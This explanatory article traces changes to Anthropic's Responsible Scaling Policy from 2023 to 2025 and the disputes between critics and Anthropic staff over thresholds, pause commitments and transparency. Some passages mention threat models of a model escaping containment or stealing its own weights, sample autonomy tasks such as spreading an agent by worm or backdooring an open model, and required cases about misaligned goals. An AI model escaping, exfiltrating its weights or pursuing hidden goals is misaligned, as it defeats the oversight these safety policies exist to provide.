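# Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: what critics say and how Anthropic explains them

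## What the first policy of September 2023 promised

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published the first version (v1.0) of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary document that states what safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases models that could help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, amended it twice in 2025 and replaced its central commitment in February 2026. Critics say that some of these changes weakened earlier promises and that Anthropic did not always say so plainly. Anthropic answers that some of the early rules worked badly and that it always meant to revise them.

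The idea came partly from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It was advising several parties on policies of this kind, and it advised Anthropic on v1.0. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies how capable a model a developer can safely handle with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

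### Safety levels and the promise to pause

The policy ranks AI systems by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale Anthropic (2023) modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant harm caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that make no practical difference yet, because they are too unreliable or offer too little beyond what a search engine does. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows a low-level ability to act on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined, apart from some early guesses.

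Anthropic measured the risk of misuse against a baseline of search engines and textbooks, and in a footnote it excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. If those models already pose a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a race to the bottom. What Anthropic should do when competitors are less careful became a central question in the later revisions.

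Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures addressed the danger of merely possessing a model, and Anthropic had to have them ready before it continued training. Deployment measures addressed the danger of people using the model, including Anthropic's own staff. The best-known commitment in v1.0 follows from this structure. Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause.

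Anthropic put the point more gently in its announcement, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". But *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said that Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally.

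The policy's procedure for a pause is fairly concrete. If a test for the next level triggers and the containment measures are ready, Anthropic applies them and continues. If they are not ready, it stops training and assesses how dangerous the model is. A model close to the next level stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model has already crossed the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model) and senior staff consider deleting them. If the test turns out to have been "overly conservative" and the model poses no risk near the next level, Anthropic may write new tests, update the policy and resume. The policy does not specify who makes that judgment.

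### When a test was due, and what counted as failing it

Anthropic promised to test its models for abilities associated with the next safety level "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even during training. Effective compute measures training scale, counting better algorithms as well as more computing. Anthropic also promised to test "every 3 months" to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

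The policy paired the fourfold testing interval with a safety buffer. Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, and it "aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x". If a model falls just short of triggering a test, its effective compute can grow at most fourfold before the next one, while the dangerous level is about sixfold away, which leaves a margin of 1.5x. This works only if the tests happen on time and the buffer really is that large. Anthropic could only aim for 6x because nobody had a reliable way to convert a test score into a multiple of compute.

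The policy also specified how hard Anthropic had to try to draw out a model's abilities. A model counted as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous capabilities immediately, or after further work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". This clause was meant to account for theft, since someone who steals the weights can cheaply fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Anthropic therefore wrote that such refusals were probably irrelevant to whether a model qualified as ASL-3.

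Version 1.0 set no pass mark for misuse, and Anthropic was still working out with biosecurity experts what to measure. It did set one for autonomy, usually called the autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) threshold, which concerns a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. The test tasks were to be ones that a competent but not world-class expert could finish in "roughly 2–8 hours". A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least 50% of the tasks. Anthropic gave five sample tasks, including building a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent across badly secured machines, planting a backdoor in an open model, and adding a feature to a web framework. It described them as "examples and as placeholders" that would almost certainly change.

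The policy is loosely drafted here. The body defines an ASL-3 model by a 50% success rate on the tasks, but the appendix uses the same rate for "warning sign evaluations", which are deliberately set low to provide the buffer. A reader could therefore think that a model that passed half the tasks had reached ASL-3, or that it was only approaching it. A reader could also wonder whether the five listed tasks were the threshold or only a sample from a wider class.

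### Security, containment and the undefined next level

Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would strengthen its security until non-state attackers were "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could not do so "without significant expense". The first category covered hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, but excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. An appendix lists the planned measures: access to the weights only through managed interfaces, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, a dedicated in-house team to simulate attacks, sweeps of the premises for intrusions, and decoys to detect break-ins. Anthropic described these as "security themes", a preview based on a forthcoming study by the research organisation RAND, and promised to publish a fuller list of the measures it had implemented once the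 study was out.

"Containment" covers more than security against thieves, since Anthropic's examples of containment risk include a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". This broader meaning makes little practical difference at ASL-3, because Anthropic judged an ASL-3 model unlikely to overcome even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. It would have made more difference at higher levels.

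Before Anthropic could release the system, world-class experts had to attack it for at least many dozens of hours per subject and fail to get seriously useful help with causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's announcement distinguished this from "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming" because the system also had to pass the test.

The list of ASL-3 containment measures also includes a promise about the next level. "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", Anthropic wrote, explaining that this meant before continuing training once the ASL-3 tests had triggered. Anthropic wanted to have rules for the next model at every stage without writing all the rules at once. It is not entirely clear how much had to be ready. The policy refers to a definition of ASL-4 abilities and tests for their warning signs. In the announcement, Anthropic went further and wrote of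 the ASL-4 *measures*, meaning the safeguards, that "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3". In 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise to define the evaluations.

### How the policy could change

Anthropic presented v1.0 as open to revision, and the announcement describes the commitments as "our current best guess". Under the policy, the board of directors must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and "any updates will be noted and reflected in this document before they are implemented". Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new level or slightly modifying the tests. Because this was a forecast, a large rewrite would depart from what Anthropic expected but would not break a rule.

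The policy also includes a more drastic emergency exception. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in the defence, Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Ordinary commercial competition falls far short of this threshold. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

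The LTBT is a body of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, which described it as independent. It was to elect a majority of the board within four years, but it had only a right to be consulted on the policy. Two of the first trustees had ties to the policy's origins. Paul Christiano had helped develop the general RSP framework, and Jason Matheny ran RAND. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), was responsible for the policy day to day, reported to the board and the LTBT every quarter, and had to note any deficiencies. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an October 2024 post, co-founder Sam McCandlish was the RSO until that month.

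A critic commenting on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, later objected that "pausing is only required until the policy is changed". The critic also doubted that the LTBT would be much of a check, since by then it was down to three members and had appointed one director when it could have appointed three. The text of v1.0 supports the point about the pause, but it also meant that Anthropic could not lower a safeguard without first changing a public document, where anyone could see the difference.

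### Why the wording carried so much weight

No outside body could rule on whether Anthropic had kept to v1.0. Anthropic's own staff ran and interpreted the tests, and its own officer reported on compliance. The security commitments called for external reviews and validation against common cybersecurity standards, but the policy mentioned audits of other safeguards only in its speculative sketch of ASL-4. Outsiders had only the text to work from. *Responsible Scaling* (2024), from the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with government guidance and suggested that companies tie their levels to numerical estimates of risk, with the ASL-3 threshold two orders of magnitude below the one for ASL-4.

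Zach Stein-Perlman tracks AI companies' safety commitments and publishes comparisons of them on his site AI Lab Watch. His *The current state of RSPs* (2024) goes through the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clause by clause. Vague wording makes such comparisons harder, even when the company means well. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), he agreed that Anthropic's intention was surely fine, but objected to a loosely worded testing schedule because he could no longer write that Anthropic had clearly committed to it.

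The standard he appealed to came from Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic. Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) proposes the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for dismissing fears of catastrophe. The test is to imagine that another developer adopts the policy word for word and puts someone in charge of it who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still keep that developer safe, or at least make it fail "in a very visible and accountable way". Bowman was giving his own view, not making a commitment on Anthropic's behalf. He also warned that rules that are too detailed too early commit a company to expensive busywork, and that rules that are too strict can force a pause with no real benefit.

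By this standard, v1.0 is uneven. A sceptic would find it hard to evade "every 3 months", but could make considerable use of the freedom to judge a test overly conservative. Stein-Perlman himself thought nobody knew how to write a policy that meets the standard without being extremely conservative.

### Anthropic's second thoughts in May 2024

In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published eight months into the policy, Anthropic credited it with giving structure to decisions about staffing and timelines. Anthropic also conceded that the text was in some cases "ambiguous and needs clarification", and that overly specific requirements on open research questions were "unlikely to stand the test of time".

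Some of the difficulties were technical. Experts disagreed about which risks mattered most, even in established fields such as biological weapons. Testers could not be sure they had found everything a model could do, however hard they tried, and at the extreme, eliciting a dangerous ability is hard to distinguish from training the model to have it. Anthropic thought fixed pass marks help a company resist commercial pressure to relax its standards but may be "somewhat crude or arbitrary". For safeguards, it now preferred to state a goal, such as keeping out non-state attackers, and have disinterested experts and the board check the detailed controls later.

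Anthropic did not withdraw any promise in doing this. It was still testing at every fourfold increase in compute and every three months. It restated its commitments to pause if necessary and to describe the next set of dangerous abilities before doing anything that required ASL-3 safeguards. About 8% of its employees were working on security or related areas. It had also set up a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the RSO. v1.0 had required such a channel only as part of reaching ASL-3.

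Stein-Perlman called this "minor good news" in the LessWrong discussion of the reflections. He still wanted a definition of ASL-4 with its tests and safeguards, clearer security commitments once the RAND study appeared, and tests for dangerous abilities by outside auditors such as METR. He asked whether the three-month rule applied during training or only afterwards, which v1.0 had left unclear. He was also puzzled by a new distinction between "red line" abilities and "yellow line" tests, because the yellow-line tests looked like v1.0's ASL-3 evaluations.

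An Anthropic employee explained that a yellow-line test is easier than the red-line test, so a model would pass it first. If a model crosses the yellow line, Anthropic pauses until stronger safeguards are ready or new tests show that the model is still below the red line. The employee added that Anthropic would ideally keep updating the yellow-line tests to stay ahead of its models until the safeguards were ready, because a pause would interrupt other projects and force it to move people around. This is consistent with the wording of v1.0, which allowed new tests, and suggests that Anthropic hoped never to need the pause.

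Stein-Perlman also wanted to see the details of the new reporting channel. The employee replied that a published policy matters little compared with whether the company upholds it, and that releasing internal documents takes time and can lead to misreading. Stein-Perlman largely accepted this and proposed as a compromise that an outside auditor read such policies and publish an opinion on them. The RAND study came out at the end of that month. In October, he pointed out that Anthropic had never published the list of security measures it had promised to release after the study.

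## The October 2024 rewrite and the dispute over whether it was weaker

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described it as a "more flexible and nuanced" approach. Critics agreed that it was more flexible, and argued about how much protection Anthropic had given up in exchange.

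### How v2.0 works

In v2.0, an ASL means only a set of protections, whereas in v1.0 it could also mean a class of models. A Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger protections, called the Required Safeguards. Under v2.0, a model might need better security against theft without stricter controls on its users.

Anthropic first runs a short preliminary assessment. A model needs a comprehensive one if it has at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed that way, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have built up. Staff then map the likely routes to harm, test a version of the model without its safety training, try to elicit its abilities as a realistic attacker would, and forecast how much the results could rise before the next round of testing. In a Capability Report, they argue that the model is well below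 every threshold. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, by then co-founder Jared Kaplan, decide whether the argument succeeds. If it fails, Anthropic treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

That last rule shifts the burden of proof. Under v1.0, a model stayed at ASL-2 until it triggered a test, but under v2.0 it stays there only as long as Anthropic can show that ASL-2 is appropriate. This could make v2.0 stricter, although the people who run Anthropic also judge whether it has shown this.

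The change log gives Anthropic's reasons for the main revisions. In the last row, "distillation" means copying a model by training another on its outputs.

| Subject | v1.0 | v2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Every 4x jump in effective compute, and every three months | Every 4x jump, or six months of accumulated improvements | Three months made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods |
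| Form of the test | Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough below the thresholds | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one |
| Effort and margin | Abilities reachable for under 1% of training cost; a 6x safety buffer | Effort matching a realistic attacker's; informal forecasts | Specific methods go out of date, and nobody can yet predict the right buffer precisely |
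| Autonomous replication (ARA) | Triggers ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation | At the level first chosen, these abilities would not require ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Specific technical and operational measures | Goals, with criteria for showing that Anthropic meets them | Anthropic can adapt as it learns more about risks and protections |
| ASL-2 security | Includes monitoring for distillation and other large-scale extraction | Leaves this out | ASL-2 models have not reached potentially harmful thresholds |

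Anthropic also took on new commitments. Before relying on ASL-3 protections, it would write a Safeguards Report arguing that they met the standard. It would publish summaries of both kinds of report when it released a model, and ask outside experts for input while preparing its assessments. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed the main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. That promise is still in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

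The change log covered what Anthropic called the most notable changes, but it omitted several that a critic might have ranked near the top. Version 1.0 had treated cyberattacks as a form of misuse that could bring a model to ASL-3, while v2.0 set no threshold for them and promised only continued study. Anthropic still had to pause training if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready. But it dropped its promise to manage its plans and finances to support a pause, and promised instead to rehearse one and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". The log also omitted a new footnote about competitors.

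### From autonomous replication to AI research

Anthropic set two Capability Thresholds in v2.0. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares what attackers with funding and up to a year could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023.

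The other threshold, for AI research and development (AI R&D), replaced the ARA trigger. A model can cross it in either of two ways. It might fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely, or it might cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. To put a number on the second, Anthropic estimated how fast effective compute had grown between 2018 and 2024:

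- computing used to train leading models grew about 4.2x a year;
- better algorithms were worth a further 2.8x;
- improvements made after training were worth another 3x, by an informal estimate.

Multiplying these gives about 35x a year. Acceleration counts as dramatic if two years of such progress happen in one, which is growth of 35 × 35, or 1,225x. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000x.

Stein-Perlman raised several technical doubts in a footnote to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so Anthropic would have to infer it from noisy benchmark results. If Anthropic waited until it observed a year of 1,000x growth in effective compute, progress would already be even faster. The 3x factor for post-training improvements might also be too high.

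He also pointed out that if spending on computing keeps growing at its old pace, doubling the overall rate would require progress in algorithms and post-training to more than double. Together they contribute 2.8 × 3, or 8.4x a year. For the total to reach 1,225x while computing still supplies only 4.2x, they would have to contribute about 290x. On a logarithmic scale, which makes yearly growth rates comparable, that is 2.7 times their former pace.

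The AI R&D threshold in v2.0 is far higher than the v1.0 threshold it replaced. Under v1.0, a model reached ASL-3 by passing half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. Under v2.0, a model that can do a wide range of software tasks of that length has reached only a checkpoint before the full threshold. By that point Anthropic "aims" to have met, or be close to meeting, the ASL-3 Security Standard, and it promises to test for the full threshold. In v1.0, Anthropic's early guesses about ASL-4 had included autonomous AI research, so v2.0 replaced an ASL-3 trigger with a capability Anthropic had once expected at ASL-4.

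The ARA tasks were meant as early signs that a model could survive on its own outside the company, while the AI R&D threshold concerns a model that speeds up AI research inside it. Anthropic argues that the AI R&D threshold is needed because rapid progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It expected to require more than ASL-3 security at that threshold, along with a strong case about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals, but it put off the details until a model reached the checkpoint.

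### The footnote on competitors

The new footnote covers a scenario in which another developer has passed a Capability Threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

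The emergency exception in v1.0 was much narrower, since only something like a rogue state could trigger it. A careless commercial rival could trigger the footnote. Anthropic also promised to lobby the government, but no longer promised to consult it first. The footnote belongs to the clause on policy changes, so the board would still have to approve and the LTBT would still have a say.

The reasoning also fits poorly with v1.0, where Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse its own. The 2023 baseline for weapons kept part of that principle, because competitors' newer models could not change whether a Claude model crossed the threshold. However, competitors could now affect what Anthropic did about a model that crossed it.

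Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the footnote was fine but wanted to distinguish two situations. In the first, a company stays behind the leaders and adds little risk because others have already created the danger. In the second, a company tries to win the race, which may add a lot of risk but still be right if it keeps a more reckless developer from winning. He argued that in the second case Anthropic should be judged by the total risk rather than its own share. He also wanted a much louder admission than the footnote promised, such as an estimate of how many deaths a year Anthropic expected to cause. The footnote became more important in 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post accompanying the next rewrite, pointed out that the policy had always contained similar language.

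### The rules Anthropic had already broken

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had fallen short of v1.0:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had used the time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks in v1.0 without first updating the policy, which on one reading of an ambiguous passage it had to do.
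- Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain it had not designed its tests to provide the 6x buffer, and relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it followed them. Better tracking addresses the missing techniques. In the other three cases, Anthropic also loosened or removed the rule it had missed. This is reasonable if the rules were bad, and the three-day delay improved the tests, which is decent evidence that the deadline was a bad rule. But a company that found its promises inconvenient would do the same, and the disclosures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

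Stein-Perlman disputed one of Anthropic's reassurances, that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low", meaning that its testers probably had not missed much of what the model could do. Yet its report on Claude 3 said the testers expected that they had missed a substantial amount. An employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the rewrite, replied that the testers had missed a significant amount, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the result. Stein-Perlman had already accepted the second point, so the remaining dispute was mostly about one badly worded sentence.

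### What Stein-Perlman praised and what he wanted

He also praised the minimum standard for preparing a model before testing, and especially the detailed, non-binding plans for ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic had published alongside the policy. The plans described four layers of defence against misuse: access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid fixes when someone gets around the other layers. He wrote that a company that will not commit to specific measures should still share its plans.

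He also accepted the main reason for stating safeguards as goals. A few weeks later, in *The current state of RSPs*, he observed that it is hard to design great tests in advance or to know which safety practices will be enough. But a policy made of goals depends heavily on who decides whether the company has met them, and he noted that under v2.0 the procedure is little more than the CEO and the RSO deciding. The LeCun Test requires a policy to constrain a sceptical company, and such a policy would not. He wanted strong external audits.

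A second Anthropic employee answered that no third party could currently perform such an audit and called the idea "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". He cited a post in which METR had disclaimed that role, and noted that Anthropic was funding new evaluators. Stein-Perlman replied that, on his reading of the post, METR had been keen to try auditing but had worked under a confidentiality agreement and without enough access, both of which Anthropic could fix. He added that auditors could also examine security, which does not require testing a model.

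Someone from METR then joined the discussion and said that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer at short notice. It also did not want to discourage rival auditors, or to let people think it was overseeing companies when it was not. But the commenter said that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint than METR's capacity, and that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that nobody could do anything useful. METR could review a draft policy, work through a checklist of good practice, or place an employee inside a company to observe, all of which take less work than a full evaluation. If METR lacked the staff for an agreed evaluation, it would probably want to say publicly that the gap was its own fault. This supports Stein-Perlman on the main point, because even if a complete audit may have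 been out of reach in 2024, Anthropic had smaller options that it did not write into the policy.

The argument over testing intervals was about Anthropic's promise to check "routinely" whether a comprehensive assessment was due. The stress-testing employee thought this already meant an assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman countered that if "routinely" means every two months, Anthropic could check after five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half. Another commenter thought Anthropic had wanted to specify when an assessment starts, since nobody knows in advance how long one will take. Stein-Perlman was content with six months for now, but he worried that when models are closer to being dangerous, a test from several months earlier will be too little evidence about the model a company is about to release. He conceded that testing each final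 model delays its release and gives the company an incentive to hurry.

He also objected that v2.0 had narrowed "containment" to security against theft and included almost nothing on models that escape, scheme or need controlling. This is a little too strong, because Anthropic expected to require a case about misaligned goals at the AI R&D threshold, but no such requirement applied to any model it had at the time. He welcomed a written rule on non-disparagement agreements but would have preferred that Anthropic not use them at all.

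### The two criticisms he withdrew

Stein-Perlman's sharpest accusation concerned Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic had released earlier in 2024. He believed v1.0 set an ASL-3 threshold of 50% on the autonomy tasks, and that Anthropic's test report had wrongly described the threshold as a "yellow line", only a warning. He wrote that he would call this a lie, except that the staff he had spoken to seemed genuinely not to understand the problem. He acknowledged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

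The stress-testing employee said it was only a difference in terminology. Another commenter reread the text and concluded that the employee was basically right. The threshold in v1.0 applied to a whole class of tasks, and the five listed were examples, so Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy by using those five as a warning.

The commenter still thought the five tasks made a poor warning. If they are typical of their class, a model that can pass exactly half the tasks in that class has an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five, so it could be at the threshold without triggering the warning. Counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries might restore some margin. Stein-Perlman apologised and later said he thought he had corrected the claim everywhere he had made it publicly.

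He also retracted his criticism of the ASL-3 Security Standard, which he had first called vaguer than the original and "very far from passing the LeCun test". He had noticed, for instance, that Anthropic expected the standard to require 5–10% of its staff to work on security, when about 8% already did in May.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agreed that Anthropic had abandoned various specifics, but he found the new standard more precise about what matters most, namely whom the company must defend against and how it must check that the defence works. Where v1.0 referred to "non-state attackers", v2.0 names criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that attack indiscriminately, but excludes states that target Anthropic in particular. Greenblatt thought the standard would still fail the LeCun Test because the guidance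 on auditing was too imprecise.

This persuaded Stein-Perlman. He wrote that nobody yet knows which protections will work best, so committing to particular ones would waste resources. He thought broader commitments were better, though strong versions of them need outside auditors. But making the standard more precise also narrowed what Anthropic promised. In v1.0 it had said that states could not steal an ASL-3 model "without significant expense", and the new standard offers no such assurance against a state that specifically targets the company.

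### SaferAI's "step backwards"

SaferAI, a group that rates how companies manage AI risks, was more critical. Shortly before the rewrite, TIME reported that SaferAI had given Anthropic 2.2 out of 5, a "moderate" score and the best of six companies. SaferAI then called v2.0 a step backwards. It mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and measures with qualitative descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. SaferAI contrasted the 50% pass mark in v1.0 with the new AI R&D threshold, and warned that Anthropic could change its standards as its models improved and competition intensified. It had expected the policy to become more specific with experience. In SaferAI's next round of ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, still ahead of every competitor but now in the "weak" category.

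Stein-Perlman went through the charge item by item in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*:

- **AI R&D threshold:** weaker, because it is much higher than the one it replaced.
- **CBRN threshold:** not really weaker, though it may leave out moderately sophisticated non-state groups.
- **ASL-3 deployment standard:** weaker. The changes did not seem huge to him, but the new standard did not seem very meaningful either.
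- **ASL-3 security standard:** not weaker, though both versions were quite vague.
- **Overall precision:** vaguer, but v1.0 had never been as precise as SaferAI suggested, since its autonomy tasks were only illustrations.

The text supports his claim about deployment. In v2.0, Anthropic dropped the minimum of many dozens of expert hours per subject and set no pass mark. Anthropic has to show that attackers are highly unlikely to "consistently" obtain information that "greatly" increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. SaferAI's complaint applies much less to ASL-2, where Anthropic kept the old list of security measures almost word for word, apart from the monitoring for distillation.

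In a similar exchange under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic objected that employees would now devise tests as they went along and send the results to a CEO with every incentive to release the model. The critic added that if Anthropic was going to weaken the policy, it should have been more open about it. Another commenter replied that v1.0 had not fully specified any test or required Anthropic to design its tests before a training run. On this reading, v1.0 had also lacked much of the precision that critics found missing from v2.0.

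## The 2025 updates and the charge that they were made quietly

Anthropic amended the policy twice in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March and version 2.2 on 14 May. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called both amendments minor. Critics thought that each had loosened a promise shortly before it had to be kept, and that Anthropic had not been open about doing so.

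Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report released with the model, says the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give its next most advanced model these protections in advance. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet on some tests related to CBRN weapons, and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the protections. Anthropic did conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and the first dispute was about whether the company had ever defined that level.

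### The new thresholds in v2.1

In v2.1, Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold and split the AI R&D threshold in two:

| Capability Threshold | What the model can do | Required Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 security and deployment expected, with details to follow |
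| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case about misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, with a similar written case expected |

The threshold numbers match the safety levels for CBRN weapons but not for AI research, where AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4. Stein-Perlman, writing when the update appeared, wondered whether the "4" was a mistake. He pointed out that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had described the update on Twitter as clarifying the ASL-4 and ASL-5 thresholds for AI research, although the policy has no ASL-5.

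The split also settled which AI R&D abilities would need protection against theft by states, which v2.0 had left open. In v2.0, Anthropic expected both kinds to need it, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". In v2.1, only dramatic acceleration required it, and a model that could replace Anthropic's junior researchers would need no more than ASL-3 security.

Stein-Perlman was slightly sad about this. He was also sorry that Anthropic had dropped its promise to spell out the case about misaligned goals once a model reached the software checkpoint, and a phrase about accountability for its reasoning. But v2.1 strengthened one commitment by requiring such a case at AI R&D-4, which Anthropic had previously only expected to do. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Overall,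 Stein-Perlman called the update minor.

### The promise to define ASL-4 tests

At the end of the v2.1 change log, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" its v1.0 promise to define the ASL-4 evaluations before training past the ASL-3 tests. It said the rule would add needless complexity because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards and add any threshold for which the new safeguards would be too weak. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

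The mismatched labels give some support to Anthropic's reason. Dangerous abilities in biology and in AI research may not arrive together, so a single "level 4" covering both is artificial. But this is a reason to stop grouping thresholds into levels, and the old promise was also meant to settle the next set of tests before a model was close enough to fail them. Anthropic could have kept that part by promising to define tests for the next threshold in each domain.

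The wording of the v2.1 change log suggests that the promise was in force until March 2025, but its original form had disappeared in October 2024. In v2.0, Anthropic promised to add the Capability Thresholds for ASL-4 in a later update, and to assess any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against them before deploying it. It no longer promised tests for the warning signs of those thresholds, and the deadline had moved from further training to deployment. In the v2.0 change log, Anthropic explained why it no longer wanted to specify tests in advance, but didn't mention that this change removed a promise about ASL-4. It first said so plainly in the v2.1 log, five and a half months later.

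A redline, which marks every changed word, would have shown the deletion at once. Anthropic lists a redline for v2.2 and for the smaller revisions of 2026, but not for v2.0 or v2.1. Readers who doubted the change log for those two versions had to compare the documents side by side.

### The article in Obsolete

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in Obsolete on the day Anthropic released Opus 4. Lovely quoted the 2023 promise and pointed out that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and had announced that it did not need ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also pointed to Anthropic's website, which had past versions of the policy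 and descriptions of major changes.

Lovely made two updates to the article. After Anthropic told him that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, he added this and replied that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations. He also clarified that the web page listing the versions did not explicitly flag the change, but that a redline linked from the page did discuss it. The only redline available at the time compared v2.2 with v2.1, so he had presumably found the v2.1 log entry, which Anthropic reprints at the back of later versions.

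When a commenter on LessWrong repeated the article's charge, an Anthropic employee answered, "This is false." The employee said that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before release and published the details. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had covered evaluations as well as thresholds, that Anthropic had not yet said what the ASL-4 safeguards for CBRN-4 would involve, and that AI R&D-4 corresponds to ASL-3.

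The employee conceded that the terminology was confusing but said Anthropic had not dropped ASL-4, because both thresholds would bring further protections. Another commenter pointed out that the only further protection AI R&D-4 would bring was the written case about misaligned goals. Because ASL-3 security was already in place, a model that crossed that threshold would trigger no new measures against theft or misuse. Lovely then said he had not meant to suggest Anthropic had dropped ASL-4, only that it had changed what it promised in 2023.

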